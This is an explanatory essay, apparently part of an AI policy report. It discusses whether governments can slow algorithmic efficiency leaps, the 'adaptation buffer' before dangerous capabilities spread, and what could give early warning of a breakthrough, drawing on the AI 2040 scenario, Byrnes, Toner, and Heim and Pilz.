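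In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A*, the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes a joint regulatory system with China as its linchpin. According to Forethought, the largest training runs in the plan grow from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. If Forethought is right, this is a problem for the plan, because each increase in compute would make the methods that governments want to suppress easier to find.

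In an online discussion of the scenario *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader noted that it gives little weight to the possibility of a small laboratory finding a new approach that needs little compute. The reader mostly agreed with the plan on this, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but considered the question important. Another replied that the plan does include significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. However, the reply does not show that governments could find such a laboratory.

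Steven Byrnes doubts that such measures could slow the spread. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the most dangerous research consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing their papers and code online. He thinks regulation of this work is too unlikely to be worth discussing, even if it were a good idea. He adds that campaigns against large language models may even help these researchers, who can present their own approach as the safer alternative. If the brain-like method he expects could run on one gaming card, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would allow dozens of such experiments at once.

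AI research assistants make enforcement even harder. In *TasteVal*, each attempt at a research task could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. A group with sixteen H100s would have about 140,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 3,500 such attempts, though it would also need access to a good AI model to direct the work.

Limits on research could still have some effect even if some people evaded them. Most AI researchers want to publish, raise money and work with colleagues, and a ban would make all of that difficult. Companies would stop funding forbidden work, and fewer people would learn how to do it. A ban would probably reduce the chance of a leap in any given year, but nobody has evidence of how much. It would also stop a lot of useful research, and any group that continued in secret would face less competition. Scher and colleagues accept serious downsides like these, including giving up beneficial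 AI and creating some risk of authoritarian control, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or expects it to come mainly from misuse, has less reason to accept them.

### Preparing instead of preventing

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should put more effort into preparation. She calls the time between a capability first becoming available and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", which is the same as Heim and Pilz's critical period. She thinks trying to stop the spread completely would require ever more intrusive controls, so it is better to use this limited time to build defences.

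A leap in algorithmic efficiency shortens the buffer between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Suppose the capability first appears in a model that costs $3 billion to train and becomes widely available once the cost falls a thousandfold, to $3 million. If a leap provides part of that reduction soon after the capability appears, ordinary progress only has to provide the rest. The last row of the table uses recent copying times, plus three months for training.

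| Leap soon after the capability appears | Buffer if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Buffer if it improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 100-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 1,000-fold | 5–10 months | 5–10 months |

These buffers last only if nobody releases or steals a model with the capability. In 2026 open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed ones on most tests, so a release can end the buffer long before training becomes cheap. A leap in efficiency therefore makes the most difference for capabilities that developers refuse to release. It also makes a release more likely, because preventing one would require many more developers to keep such models private.

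*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides preparation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. For a cyberattack, these could mean restricting who can use a hacking model, fixing software flaws, and keeping backups so that a hospital can restore its records. A sudden efficiency gain mostly weakens efforts to avoid harmful use, because people who train their own model don't need anyone's permission to use it. Software fixes and backups work just as well whoever built the attacker's model.

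Leading companies can help by giving defenders early access to new models. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview about five months before an open-weight model could also build complete attacks. After a sudden efficiency gain, the inventor could offer defenders a much stronger model. If the inventor published the method at the same time, defenders would have only about as long to prepare as rivals need to train their own version. Withholding the method until defenders have used the model would give them more time.

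Many defences take longer than that. Regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. Governments can start some measures before they know which capability will appear, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Because the buffer is unpredictable, they have reason to start these measures early. Heim and Pilz recommend early action, including stronger controls on compute if necessary, above all for capabilities that favour the attacker.

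Preparation would help much less against the danger that worries MIRI, which is losing control of a superintelligent system. Scher and colleagues argue that humanity might be unable to recover from such a failure. If they are right, there may be no adequate defence to build during the buffer, and delay would be useful mainly for learning how to make such systems safe.

### What could give early warning?

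Cheap experiments could reveal some leaps in efficiency before anyone used them at full scale. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows up in training runs below 10^17 FLOP, which each cost less than a dollar at 2025 prices. A public institute could compare promising new methods with the Transformer at several sizes and look for an advantage that grows with scale. Even a run of 10^20 FLOP would cost about $100, so skilled staff would be the main expense. These tests would miss secret methods and those that help only in very large models, and they would raise false alarms about methods that stop helping at larger scale.

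A model that performs much better than expected from its training compute is another sign, but ordinary progress can look similar. According to Hampton, the Chinese start-up 01.AI reported in late 2024 that its Yi-Lightning model had cost $3 million to train, compared with an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which was released roughly 20 months earlier. That is about a 30-fold saving. Over the same period, ordinary progress would cut costs about sixfold at a rate of threefold a year, or about 46-fold at tenfold a year. Even if the company's figure was accurate, Yi-Lightning's low cost was therefore not clear evidence of a leap.

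Unusually fast learning would be harder to explain in other ways. If a system could master varied, unfamiliar jobs from a few hours of practice, and rivals with similar compute and data couldn't match it for months, its developer probably had a new learning method. Outsiders might also notice, as Flyorov did, that a group of productive researchers had suddenly stopped publishing on a subject. But companies now keep so much of their work secret for commercial reasons that a halt in publishing on its own would be weak evidence of a breakthrough.

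The earliest reliable warning would come from inside the company that made the discovery. A government could require developers to confidentially report any method that cuts training compute more than tenfold in their own tests, before they use it in a large run. The European, Californian and New York laws don't specifically require this. Such a rule would cover large companies better than small groups, which might not know about it or might ignore it.

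Even good monitoring might leave little time to respond. Byrnes estimates that his brain-like method would need at most about 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. If he is right, a team of 60 could do it in six months, provided they could split the work without losing efficiency.
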